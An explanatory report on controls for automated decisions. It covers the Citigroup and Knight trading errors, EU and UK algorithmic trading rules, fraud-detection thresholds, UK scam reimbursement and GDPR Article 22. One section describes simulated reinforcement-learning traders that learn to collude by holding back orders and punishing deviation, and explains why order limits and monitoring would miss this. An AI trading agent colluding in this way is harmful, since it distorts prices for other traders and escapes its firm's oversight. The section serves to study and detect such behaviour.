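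A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. The other warnings were soft blocks, which the trader overrode with one click. The one warning about the basket's total value gave no figure because of the missing data. A final confirmation box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

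This is what happened to the 349 orders:

| Outcome | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended them part-way | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before suspension or cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

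The automatic controls stopped most of the basket. The execution algorithm also slowed the sale, because it was designed to match the day's volume-weighted average price and so spread the orders over the rest of the day. Even so, within 14 minutes Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

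The hard blocks did not stop the whole basket because they applied to individual orders. Each order could be worth up to $2 billion, and the average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, compared with about $166,000 in the intended basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added it in London eleven days after the accident.

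This failure also complicates the case for human approval. A person saw the order, checked a figure and confirmed it twice, but the confirmation added little protection because the warning screen made it easy to continue and hard to see a reason to stop. People often dismiss warnings, and why they do is a question for broader research on human reviewers.

### Which trading do the rules cover?

The price falls of May 2022, which were especially sharp in the Nordic countries, led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to examine how firms limit their orders. ESMA published the results in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing isn't binding, but it explains how ESMA interprets two sets of binding rules, MiFID II (the EU's main law on investment firms) and RTS 6 (the detailed standard for algorithmic trading). The UK has applied its own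 version of RTS 6 since leaving the EU.

ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if software determines the timing, price, quantity or another feature of an order, even if a trader must authorise it. It rejects some firms' argument that their trading isn't algorithmic because a person approves each order. Software that only points out an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided a person decides the details and the execution isn't algorithmic either. On this reading, Citigroup's sale became algorithmic when its software began dividing the orders, regardless of what the trader had clicked.

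Under this interpretation, a firm cannot avoid testing and order limits just by paying someone to press an approval button.

An investment firm that buys its trading software from another company remains fully responsible for complying with the rules, and its contract should allow it to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm that lets clients send orders through its systems must apply its own limits to those orders, even if the clients have their own.

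The US market access rule governs the connection to the exchange rather than the trading software. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Brokers with direct access to a market must have controls designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The capital limit has to cover the firm as a whole. Knight was the kind of firm the rule was meant for, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it in several ways, including by failing to link its position limits to its orders.

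The EU's AI Act adds little here because it does not currently class AI-based trading as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is reviewed annually.

### Testing

Before an algorithm trades, the firm must check that the algorithm works with the exchange's systems, behaves as intended and can cope with a stressed market. RTS 6 requires the firm's systems to handle twice the highest volume of messages or trades of the previous six months.

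The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately, which can miss faults that arise between them. A test that followed a mistaken order from the trader's screen to the exchange, with the price feed switched off, might have revealed both the false −58,000,000 and the missing limit on the basket.

Firms must retest an algorithm after a "material change", which could be a new decision rule, a new market or a retrained machine learning model. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a model's typical order grows by 2% with each weekly recalibration, each change looks small, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. A firm can catch this by comparing the current algorithm with the last version it fully tested, rather than with last week's.

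### Limits on each order

RTS 6 requires five kinds of check before an order reaches the market. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Control | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Distance from the market price | Reject an order to buy at £12 when the share trades at £10 |
| Maximum order value | Money | Reject any order above £1 million |
| Maximum order volume | Number of shares | Reject any order above 50,000 shares |
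| Message limit | New orders, changes and cancellations | Stop at 500 messages a second |
| Execution throttle | Repeated use of a strategy | Switch the strategy off after 20 repetitions until a person restarts it |

Order-size limits work against a mistake like Citigroup's if the firm sets them low enough. They would have done little about Knight, whose individual child orders were small and close to the market price. An execution throttle would have worked better there. ESMA also expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order. Knight's router lacked this check, which would have stopped Power Peg soon after it filled the first customer's order.

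How much protection a price collar gives depends on its reference price. If a 5% collar follows the latest market price, an algorithm can sell through five successive falls of 3%, a total drop of 14%, without breaching it. Citigroup's execution system had a control that avoided this problem by measuring movement from the price when the order arrived. Staff had widened its limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. The control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders.

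Tightening any of these limits catches more errors but also blocks more legitimate orders, perhaps when a client urgently needs to sell. ESMA wants firms to record how often each limit takes effect, which gives them some evidence for adjusting it. A limit that has never stopped an order may be working as a last resort, or it may be too high to be useful, like Citigroup's $2 billion limit.

### Hard and soft blocks

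The EU rules require firms to enforce these limits with hard blocks. ESMA strongly recommends also setting lower soft blocks, which a trader can override, to warn the trader before they reach the absolute limit.

ESMA doesn't regard a block on an order as hard if the trading desk can dismiss it itself. Traders may not override a hard block on their own or with only a colleague's consent. The firm first has to review the limit thoroughly, and any change should involve its risk management and compliance staff. Traders also may not split a blocked order into smaller ones to get around the limit.

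ESMA recommends that soft blocks require traders to take an active step to continue, such as retyping the order's details. At Citigroup, retyping the amount might have exposed the mistake, because the trader would have had to enter 58 million as the quantity a second time, but the trader might also have repeated the mistake. Because a soft block can only prompt someone to think, a firm needs hard blocks to prevent losses it can't afford.

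### Live monitoring

The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk control team must both watch the trading as it happens. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, and an IT department generally lacks the authority to challenge a trader.

Citigroup had monitoring teams, but on the morning of the accident one team was on leave and had handed its duties to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them while busy telephoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31 a.m., about 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the orders.

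A single alert giving the combined value of the suspended orders would have been far more useful than hundreds about individual shares.

### Kill switches

If the automatic limits fail and the people watching notice, they can use a kill switch to cancel outstanding orders for one algorithm, one market or everything the firm trades.

The switch has to work quickly, and someone must have permission to use it. Citigroup's trader noticed a problem at 9:07 a.m. but took several attempts to cancel the basket, succeeding at 9:10:30. At the sale's average pace, the algorithm would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes. Knight's staff had no rule about when to disconnect the router and spent far longer looking for the cause.

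Stopping a trading algorithm can also cause problems. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that has sold shares but not yet made the matching purchase loses money if the price rises. A market maker that withdraws also makes it harder for other people to trade. These risks make staff hesitate, which is a good reason to agree in advance on the conditions for stopping. For example, a firm could let anyone on the risk team halt an algorithm whose position exceeds twice its limit, without first finding out why.

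### Exchange halts

An exchange can stop trading for everybody without identifying which firm caused the problem, even if that firm's own controls have failed.

The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for buyers to return. US exchanges later introduced price bands for individual shares, with a five-minute pause if trading cannot continue within them. They also revised the thresholds for halting the whole market. Except late in the day, trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

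These market-wide halts are a crude protection. The 4% fall during Citigroup's accident would not have reached even the lowest threshold. Some economists also worry about a "magnet effect", in which people who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins and so cause it. A halt in one market can also push sellers into another that is still open, so exchanges need to coordinate.

### Annual self-assessment

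A firm covered by RTS 6 must review its algorithms, controls and lines of responsibility every year. ESMA wants the review to state whether the firm complies with each article of the standard. The risk management department leads the work, and senior managers must approve it. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms operate, and the firm must be able to explain how any AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

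In the US, a broker's chief executive must certify each year that its controls comply with the market access rule. Five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed.

In their annual review, Knight's staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data when the market opened. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. An annual review is most useful when it starts from possible accidents and checks whether controls would prevent them, because listing existing controls doesn't show which ones are missing.

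### What the FCA found at ten firms

For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many, an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's servers. Firms also released new algorithms cautiously, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

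The weaknesses were mostly in the work surrounding those controls. Some firms hadn't defined what counted as a material change or said who was responsible for particular limits. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who built them. Although firms that bought algorithms remained legally responsible, they relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the software was developed.

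The FCA asked two firms for formal attestations of improvement. Its findings are encouraging about the sector's basic safeguards, but they come from documents, data requests and meetings with a small sample of firms. Citigroup also had a long list of controls before May 2022, and their main gap became obvious only when a very large order got through.

### Learning traders that collude

All these controls are meant to prevent too much trading, or trading at the wrong price. Algorithms that learn might also cause harm by trading too little.

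Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several reinforcement learning programs trade on private information about what an asset is worth. Each program learns from the profits its own trades bring. The programs came to earn more than competing traders would, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude. Simulations of sellers of ordinary products have produced a similar result, but the trading programs keep profits up by holding back their orders.

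Suppose two traders each know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. Every share they buy raises the price by 1p, and each trader pays the final price for all its shares.

| | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 400 | £108 | £1,600 |
| They hold back | 300 | £106 | £1,800 |

Holding back is hard to sustain, because either trader could earn £2,025 by buying 450 shares while the other bought 300. According to an earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues, the programs overcome this problem in two ways.

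The first is a price-trigger strategy. Each trader can see the price but not the other's order. If both hold back, the price should end at £106. If it reaches £107.50, a trader that held back can infer that the other has probably bought more than its share, and can respond by trading aggressively for a while. Two rounds of competition would cost the cheat £400, more than the £225 it gained. This works only if random trading by other people is modest. If their orders often move the price by £3 either way, they could easily explain a price of £107.50.

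When the price is too noisy for this, the programs can reach a similar result through a learning error that the researchers call over-pruning. Suppose a program buys 400 shares and an unrelated price movement causes a large loss. The program then gives that order size a low estimate and seldom tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the price movement had caused a large gain instead, the program would have repeated the order and soon corrected its estimate. Random price movements affect large orders more than small ones, so the program tends to discard large orders first. If every trader learns this way, they all end up placing small orders and earning high profits.

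Outsiders who trade against these programs would face less accurate prices. In the example, the price reflects half of the £12 of good news when the traders hold back, and two-thirds when they compete. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the simulated collusion also made the market less liquid, and that the form of collusion based on learning errors persisted even where prices were otherwise efficient.

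Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement. This is a fair point about antitrust law, because a program that has mistakenly stopped placing large orders has not made an agreement. The objection doesn't change the economic result, which is that prices in the simulation contained less information than they would have under competition.

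It is much less certain that this happens in real markets. The simulated traders faced a stable environment with few informed rivals, but in real markets firms keep entering with new methods, and any firm that spotted the underpriced share could buy it. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) addresses part of this objection by modelling a moderately large number of learning traders, though still in a simulation.

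### Could order limits catch it?

Order limits would almost certainly miss this kind of collusion, because the orders are smaller than competitive ones. They could even make it worse. In the example, a maximum of 350 shares would allow both traders to hold back at 300 but prevent them from competing at 400. Price collars and exchange halts would not trigger either, since the price moves less than it should. Colluding would not require the programs to send an unusual number of messages, and the trading would look calm and profitable to the staff monitoring it.

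Testing is a better place to look. A firm could run several copies of its algorithm against one another in a simulated market and see whether their orders shrink over time. It could then force one copy to trade more and watch how the others respond, although a punishing response would reveal only the price-trigger strategy. To detect over-pruning, the firm would have to make the program retry the order sizes it had abandoned and check whether they were really unprofitable. The FCA found that some firms' tests focused on whether an algorithm worked properly and left market conduct largely to surveillance after trading, so these tests would be a change for them.

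Regulators could also study when prices change. If informed traders hold back, more of the price change should come after a public announcement. In the example, £6 of the £12 change would come after it, instead of £4. But a large jump on the day of an announcement may only mean that few people knew the news beforehand.

Neither approach deals easily with firms that have no contact with each other but use the same model. The 2026 survey points out that markets can cope with many naive traders if their mistakes are independent, but traders using the same model may make the same mistakes. Each firm's annual self-assessment covers only its own algorithms, so a regulator would have to compare the firms' models to find the problem.

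## How does a fraud system decide whom to block?

A fraud system estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent and blocks it if approving it would cost the firm more, on average, than rejecting it. Fraud is rare, so even a fairly accurate model can stop many more honest customers than criminals. How many honest customers it stops depends on which costs the firm counts, and the law can change those costs. In the UK, losses to one kind of payment scam fell by about a fifth after banks had to start reimbursing eligible victims in October 2024.

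### From checkout to decision

When a customer pays by card online, a typical system first applies fixed rules, such as refusing any card reported stolen. A model then scores the payment. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat of the online payment processor Stripe says the company's model uses whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card and how often banks have declined the card in the past day.

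The software approves a payment if its score is below a threshold, and blocks it or sends it to an analyst if the score is above. Stripe's *How we built it* says the company's software examines more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds. It can also ask for an additional security check, which gives an honest customer a chance to complete the purchase.

Banks follow a similar process, which *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) divides into issuing alerts, investigating them, acting against suspected fraudsters and monitoring the results. Software usually issues the alerts, and people do most of the rest. Staff can therefore adjust the rules after a new kind of fraud appears.

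### Why most alarms are false

Stripe puts fraud at about 1 in every 1,000 payments. Suppose a model screens 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged payments, or 7.4%, are fraudulent. The other 999 are legitimate payments, known as false positives. Catching every fraud would raise the fraudulent share only to 9.1%. Flagging 0.1% of legitimate payments instead of 1% would raise it to 44%.

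Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 98.98% of payments correctly, but a system that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues recommend measures that exclude the huge number of correctly approved payments, mainly precision, the share of alerts that are fraudulent (7.4% here), and recall, the share of frauds that the system catches (80%).

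Fraud is rare according to official statistics, though these usually measure it by value. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank put fraud at about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion. The rate for cards is higher. In France, the card fraud rate fell below 0.05% for the first time in the first half of 2025 (Banque de France, 2026).

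### Setting the threshold

Let s be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, F the cost of blocking a legitimate payment and M the cost of missing a fraud. Then

expected cost of blocking = (1 − s) × F

expected cost of approving = s × M

Blocking is cheaper when

s > F / (F + M)

For the two banks in the earlier example, which put the cost of a wrong block at £10 and £2, the thresholds are 9.1% and 2%. The £100 purchase they disagreed about had a 5% chance of being fraudulent, which is between the two thresholds.

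Suppose an online shop makes a 10% profit on a $100 sale. If it blocks an honest customer, it loses $10 of profit and perhaps $20 of goodwill, meaning future purchases that the customer makes elsewhere. If it misses a fraud, the cardholder disputes the payment and the shop has to return the $100. This reversal is called a chargeback, and the shop also pays a $15 fee for it. The threshold is therefore 30/(30 + 115), or about 21%.

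If the shop leaves goodwill out, the threshold falls to 10/125, or 8%. Suppose 1,000 payments have scores between the two thresholds, with an average of 14%. The shop now blocks all of them, turning away 860 honest customers to stop 140 frauds. By its own calculation it gains $7,500, because it prevents $16,100 of fraud and loses $8,600 of profit. With goodwill included, blocking the honest customers costs $25,800, so the shop loses $9,700. Lost goodwill is also the hardest cost to measure, because the shop has no record of the purchases that customers would have made.

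The omission matters most for small sales:

| Sale | Threshold with goodwill | Threshold without goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 39% | 5% |
| $100 | 21% | 8% |
| $1,000 | 11% | 9% |

In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) derive a similar formula for a system that Amazon uses to choose which orders to investigate. They normally value a stolen item at what the shop paid for it. In the $100 example, this would reduce the cost of a missed fraud to $105 and raise the threshold slightly, to 22%. They also include the cost of an investigation.

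Fraudsters adapt to any fixed threshold by keeping their orders just below it. FraudFox therefore gives extra weight to recent orders near the threshold when it updates its model. Butler and colleagues show that losses from missed fraud fell after Amazon introduced the system, but their chart compares smoothed trends, and they don't say how much losses fell.

### Does a larger payment deserve more suspicion?

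Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, set a separate threshold for each payment from a bank's point of view. They assume that a missed fraud costs the full amount, A, and that acting on an alert costs a fixed sum, c, because staff have to contact the cardholder whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The bank should then act when

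s > c / A

If contacting the cardholder costs €10, the bank should stop a €50 payment when the chance of fraud is above 20%, and a €1,000 payment when it is above 1%. A €1,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €100, so the bank should stop it even though it is probably legitimate. This works only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. A model could rank payments correctly but give each one twice its true chance of fraud, and the bank would then stop too many.

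This rule is the same as multiplying the amount by the probability of fraud and acting when the result exceeds €10. Butler and colleagues call this wrong because it would send almost every expensive order for investigation and delay good customers. The disagreement comes from what happens to an honest customer after an alert. If the payment goes through after a quick text message, the fixed cost is reasonable. If the customer gives up, the firm also loses its margin, which grows with the price. This is why the shop's threshold in the table above never falls below about 9%, however expensive the item.

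Höppner and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could add a cost for the cardholder's inconvenience. Adding €20 for each honest customer blocked would raise the threshold for blocking the €1,000 payment from 1% to 2.9%.

#### Training a model on money

Standard training penalises a mistake about a €5 payment as heavily as one about a €5,000 payment. Höppner and colleagues changed the objective function so that the penalty depends on the money at stake. For a fraudulent payment with score s, the penalty is

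(1 − s) × A + s × c

and for a legitimate payment it is s × c. With c at €10 and a score of 0.6, a €5,000 fraud adds €2,006 to the total that the training tries to reduce, and a €50 fraud adds €26.

The researchers applied this to logistic regression and to boosted decision trees, which combine many simple models. One test used 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, including 492 frauds. The other used 31,763 transactions from a large bank, including 506 frauds. Five times, they split the data in half, trained the models on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves.

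| Data | Saving with logistic regression | Saving with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments, average total per test | €2,006 | €169 |
| Bank transactions, average per transaction | €0.62 | €3.25 |

The savings are relative to the standard version of each model. Both versions used the payment-specific thresholds, so the gains came from the training. Höppner and colleagues point out that €0.62 adds up when a bank processes more than 100,000 transactions a day. But 1.6% of the transactions in the bank's data were fraudulent, much higher than in ordinary payments, so the saving on an average payment would probably be smaller.

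On the bank's data, the new logistic regression saved the most money but had the worst F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) also found no correlation between F1 scores and cost savings. This can happen because F1 ignores the size of each fraud. If there are ten frauds, nine of €10 and one of €2,000, a model that catches only the nine small ones has a recall of 90% and prevents €90 of losses, while one that catches only the large one has a recall of 10% and prevents €2,000.

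### What happens to the payments nobody completes

A firm learns that it approved a fraudulent payment when the cardholder disputes it, which can take weeks or months. It gets no such information about a payment it blocked, so it doesn't know whether the buyer was a thief or an honest person who went to another shop.

Manapat explains how blocking payments distorted Stripe's data when it trained a new model a year after the blocking began. The new model used the same method and the same amount of data as before, but looked much worse in testing. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but the main cause was that the old model had already blocked the most obvious frauds. These were missing from the data, so the new model had few examples to learn from. Because a firm doesn't see how blocked payments would have turned out, it also cannot check a shop's complaint that it blocks too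 many good customers.

Stripe's solution was to approve a small random share of high-scoring payments. In Manapat's illustration, which assumes a much higher fraud rate than real payments have, a system scores a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. Instead, it approves a random 5% of those and waits to see which turn out to be fraudulent.

| | Score of 50 or below | Score above 50, let through |
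|---|---|---|
| Payments with a known outcome | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Each of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that Stripe lets through represents 20 such payments, so Stripe multiplies the results from this sample by 20. It estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments were fraudulent, a precision of 80%. Blocking all 100,000 would have caught 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. When Stripe trains the next model, it gives each of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20 for the same reason.

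The information is expensive because, at $115 for each missed fraud, the 4,000 frauds would cost $460,000, while approving the 1,000 honest customers would save only $30,000. Stripe reduces the cost by letting through many payments just above the threshold, where it is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. An approved payment that had a 20% chance of approval gets a weight of 5, and one that had a 0.1% chance gets a weight of 1,000. Weights this large make the estimates unstable, because one unexpected result counts as a thousand.

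*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes control groups of this kind as a common remedy, but warns that human investigators miss some frauds, so even the available labels contain errors. Insurers have a related problem because they learn whether claims are fraudulent mainly by investigating them. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes usually investigating the most suspicious claims, while giving every other claim a small chance of investigation. This would let an insurer discover types of fraud that its model does not yet detect.

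Missing labels can also hide unequal treatment. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) tested thresholds that appeared to give older and younger people equal false positive rates. When some labels were unreliable, the rates a firm would have measured differed from the real ones. Discarding older training data seemed to reduce this error, but it widened the difference between the age groups.

### Which cases should analysts review?

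*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes that the median case takes six minutes to review and that some take much longer, so the average is about 7.2 minutes. At that rate, reviewing all 1,079 alerts in the earlier example would occupy 16 analysts for an eight-hour day and find at most 80 frauds.

Review is worthwhile when it costs less than the better of the two automatic decisions. Suppose it costs $3 to review the $100 sale. An analyst who never made a mistake should see every payment with a score between 2.6% and 90%. Real analysts make mistakes, and PixSim assumes that they stop 85% of frauds by someone who has taken over an account, but only 55% of scams in which the victim sends the money. It also assumes that they refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review. Applying these rates to the same sale gives narrower ranges:

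| Frauds the analyst stops | Approve | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, with no honest customer refused | Below 2.6% | 2.6% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 85% | Below 4.0% | 4.0% to 56% | Above 56% |
| 55% | Below 6.1% | 6.1% to 32% | Above 32% |

The less accurate the analysts are, the fewer payments they should review. PixSim's accuracy rates are assumptions without a public source, so a firm would have to measure its own analysts' accuracy before using such a table.

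A firm with too few analysts to review the whole range has to choose among these cases. An analyst can save the most on a payment with a 21% score, which has an expected cost of about $24 whether the software approves or blocks it. Reviewing the highest scores first would waste analysts' time, because automatically blocking a payment with a 99% score costs only 30 cents on average. Larger payments usually deserve priority too, because more money depends on the decision.

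Staff numbers also change. PixSim sends its baseline team of six enough alerts to keep five people fully occupied. If half the team is absent, the remaining three can review at most 60% of the alerts, and the rest may wait until it is too late to stop the payments. FraudFox calculates a range of settings in advance, each with a different balance between the number of investigations and the fraud they catch, so managers can choose the one that fits the available staff.

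#### Matching cases to analysts

"Learning to defer" methods train software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Early methods assigned each case to whoever was most likely to be right about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that this would send every case to the best analyst, even though that analyst has time for only a few.

Suppose Ana judges 95% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones correctly, Ben judges 93% and 60% correctly, and each can take one case. Ana is better at both kinds. Giving her the easy case and Ben the hard one produces 1.55 correct decisions on average, but swapping the cases produces 1.78.

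*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on each analyst's workload and different costs for rejecting an honest applicant and accepting a fraudulent one. Testing such methods requires many decisions by many analysts, and firms seldom publish this data. *FiFAR* (2023) therefore provides simulated decisions by 50 artificial analysts and uses them to compare methods in 300 scenarios. The results show how the methods perform if people behave like the simulated analysts, but real analysts may tire, learn or copy the software's advice.

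Analysts also need to know why the software flagged a payment. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues write that a complex model may produce fewer false alarms but make each one harder to investigate. Stripe chose a complex neural network and built separate tools to explain its scores. These tools show, for example, whether the cardholder's name matches the email address and how many cards people have used from the same internet address.

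### When the law moves the loss

How much a missed fraud costs a bank depends on who has to cover the loss. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal persuades someone to send a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as a builder or a police officer. The customer authorises the payment, so without a reimbursement rule the bank may bear little of the loss.

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that received the money pays half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who did not take enough care. The rule excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

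The following example shows how the rule changes the best threshold for a £1,000 transfer if wrongly stopping a payment costs the bank £20 and handling a victim's complaint costs £5.

| Share of the loss the sending bank bears | Cost of a missed scam to the bank | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | £5 | 80% |
| Half | £505 | 3.8% |
| All | £1,005 | 2.0% |

The bank can stop far more payments without any change to the prediction or the software. Splitting the loss also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. But neither bank bears the full £1,000 loss, so each will tolerate slightly more fraud than a bank that did.

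#### Did the rule reduce scams?

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, estimates that the value of scams was 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms reimbursed 65% of losses, up from 54%. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

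Many large banks already reimbursed victims under a voluntary code, so their incentives changed less than in the example. Consistent with this, firms outside the code were more likely to report major new controls, and scams fell most at firms that had started with the highest fraud rates. One firm outside the code introduced new models and began delaying risky payments, and it called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

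This is reasonable evidence that the rule changed behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much fraud it prevented. The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no comparison group. They also had to leave out scams that victims took more than six months to report, and victims of investment scams may take up to 18 months.

Criminals may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. Subtracting this increase from the smaller £73 million fall would be misleading because these scams were already growing before the rule, and the evaluation's measure of total scams includes many of them.

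The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a reimbursement rate of 88% by value over the 18 months to March 2026, compared with Frontier Economics' 65%. According to Frontier Economics, the regulator's rate excludes claims that firms consider ineligible, while the 65% covers nearly all confirmed losses. Of about 438,300 claims, 301,500 were in scope, and firms rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care. Customers' chances still depended on their bank, with Frontier Economics finding reimbursement rates from 21% to 94%, though differences in record-keeping explain some of this range.

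In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on bank transfers in 2024, according to FinTech Global's *Payment fraud hits €4.2bn as criminals adapt to SCA*. A bank there that counted only its own losses would leave most of this harm out of its objective function. Hayashi (2026) found that the rate at which US debit cardholders lose money to fraud had continued to rise, in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*.

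### How many honest customers do firms stop?

Public statistics cover fraud much more fully than false declines, the legitimate payments that firms refuse on suspicion of fraud. Most available figures on false declines come from companies that sell fraud protection or payment services.

Stripe says it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, it blocks about as many honest payments as there are attempted frauds. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, by the market research firm Javelin, estimated that false declines affected 1 in 15 US consumers in 2017. Both figures could be right. Someone who makes 70 payments a year, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, has a 6.8% chance, or about 1 in 15, of having at least one wrongly blocked.

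That calculation assumes every customer faces the same risk of a false decline, which is unlikely. A person who travels often or uses a privacy service may look suspicious every time, so fewer people would experience false declines, but some would experience many. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. This supports including customer goodwill when setting the threshold. However, Visa sells software to reduce false declines, and people with several declined payments may also differ from other customers.

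The UK evaluation, which covers bank transfers, is the closest thing to official evidence. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had increased delays and interruptions in some cases, mainly for payments and customers that firms considered risky, including cryptocurrency and international payments, and people who might be vulnerable. It found limited evidence of wider harm, and use of the UK's instant payment system continued to grow.

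But growth in total payments is a weak test, because a customer whose rent payment is held up will usually try again rather than stop using bank transfers. The evaluation also leaves wrongly stopped payments out of its estimate of the net benefit. If each one cost the customer £20 in time and trouble, 850,000 a year would cancel out the lower estimate of £17 million. Banks could check whether the true number is close to that by counting the payments they stop and later release as legitimate.

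#### Closed accounts

There is even less evidence on how often firms wrongly close accounts. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they had frozen suspicious accounts or tightened their checks for mule accounts, but the evaluation doesn't estimate how many of the people affected were honest.

Wrongly closing an account can do far more harm than wrongly declining a purchase, and most of that harm falls on the customer. Suppose a bank expects £50 of future profit from an account, but would have to pay £500 if it turned out to be a mule account. If the bank counts only its own costs, it should close the account when the chance of misuse exceeds 50/550, or 9%. If the closure would cost an honest customer £1,000 because wages and rent payments failed, including that cost would raise the threshold to 1,050/1,550, or 68%.

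The bank also cannot see how a closed account would have been used had it stayed open, and leaving a random share of suspected mule accounts open to find out would probably put other people's money at risk. Unless it investigates further, it may learn of its mistakes mainly from customers who use their rights to contest the decision.

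## When does the law require a person in the decision?

EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person. It probably covers closing a bank account, but not most decisions to decline a card, rank a post or trade shares. Where it applies, a firm can often still automate the decision if the person can ask a human to reconsider it. The strictest rule protects people who work through apps. Under an EU directive that member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, only a human may suspend or close a driver's account.

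### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, said that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision about the person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

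The court interprets "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Processing is "solely" automated if no person has a meaningful part in the decision, even if an employee approves every output without looking at the case. A legal effect alters someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. The GDPR's examples of decisions with significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

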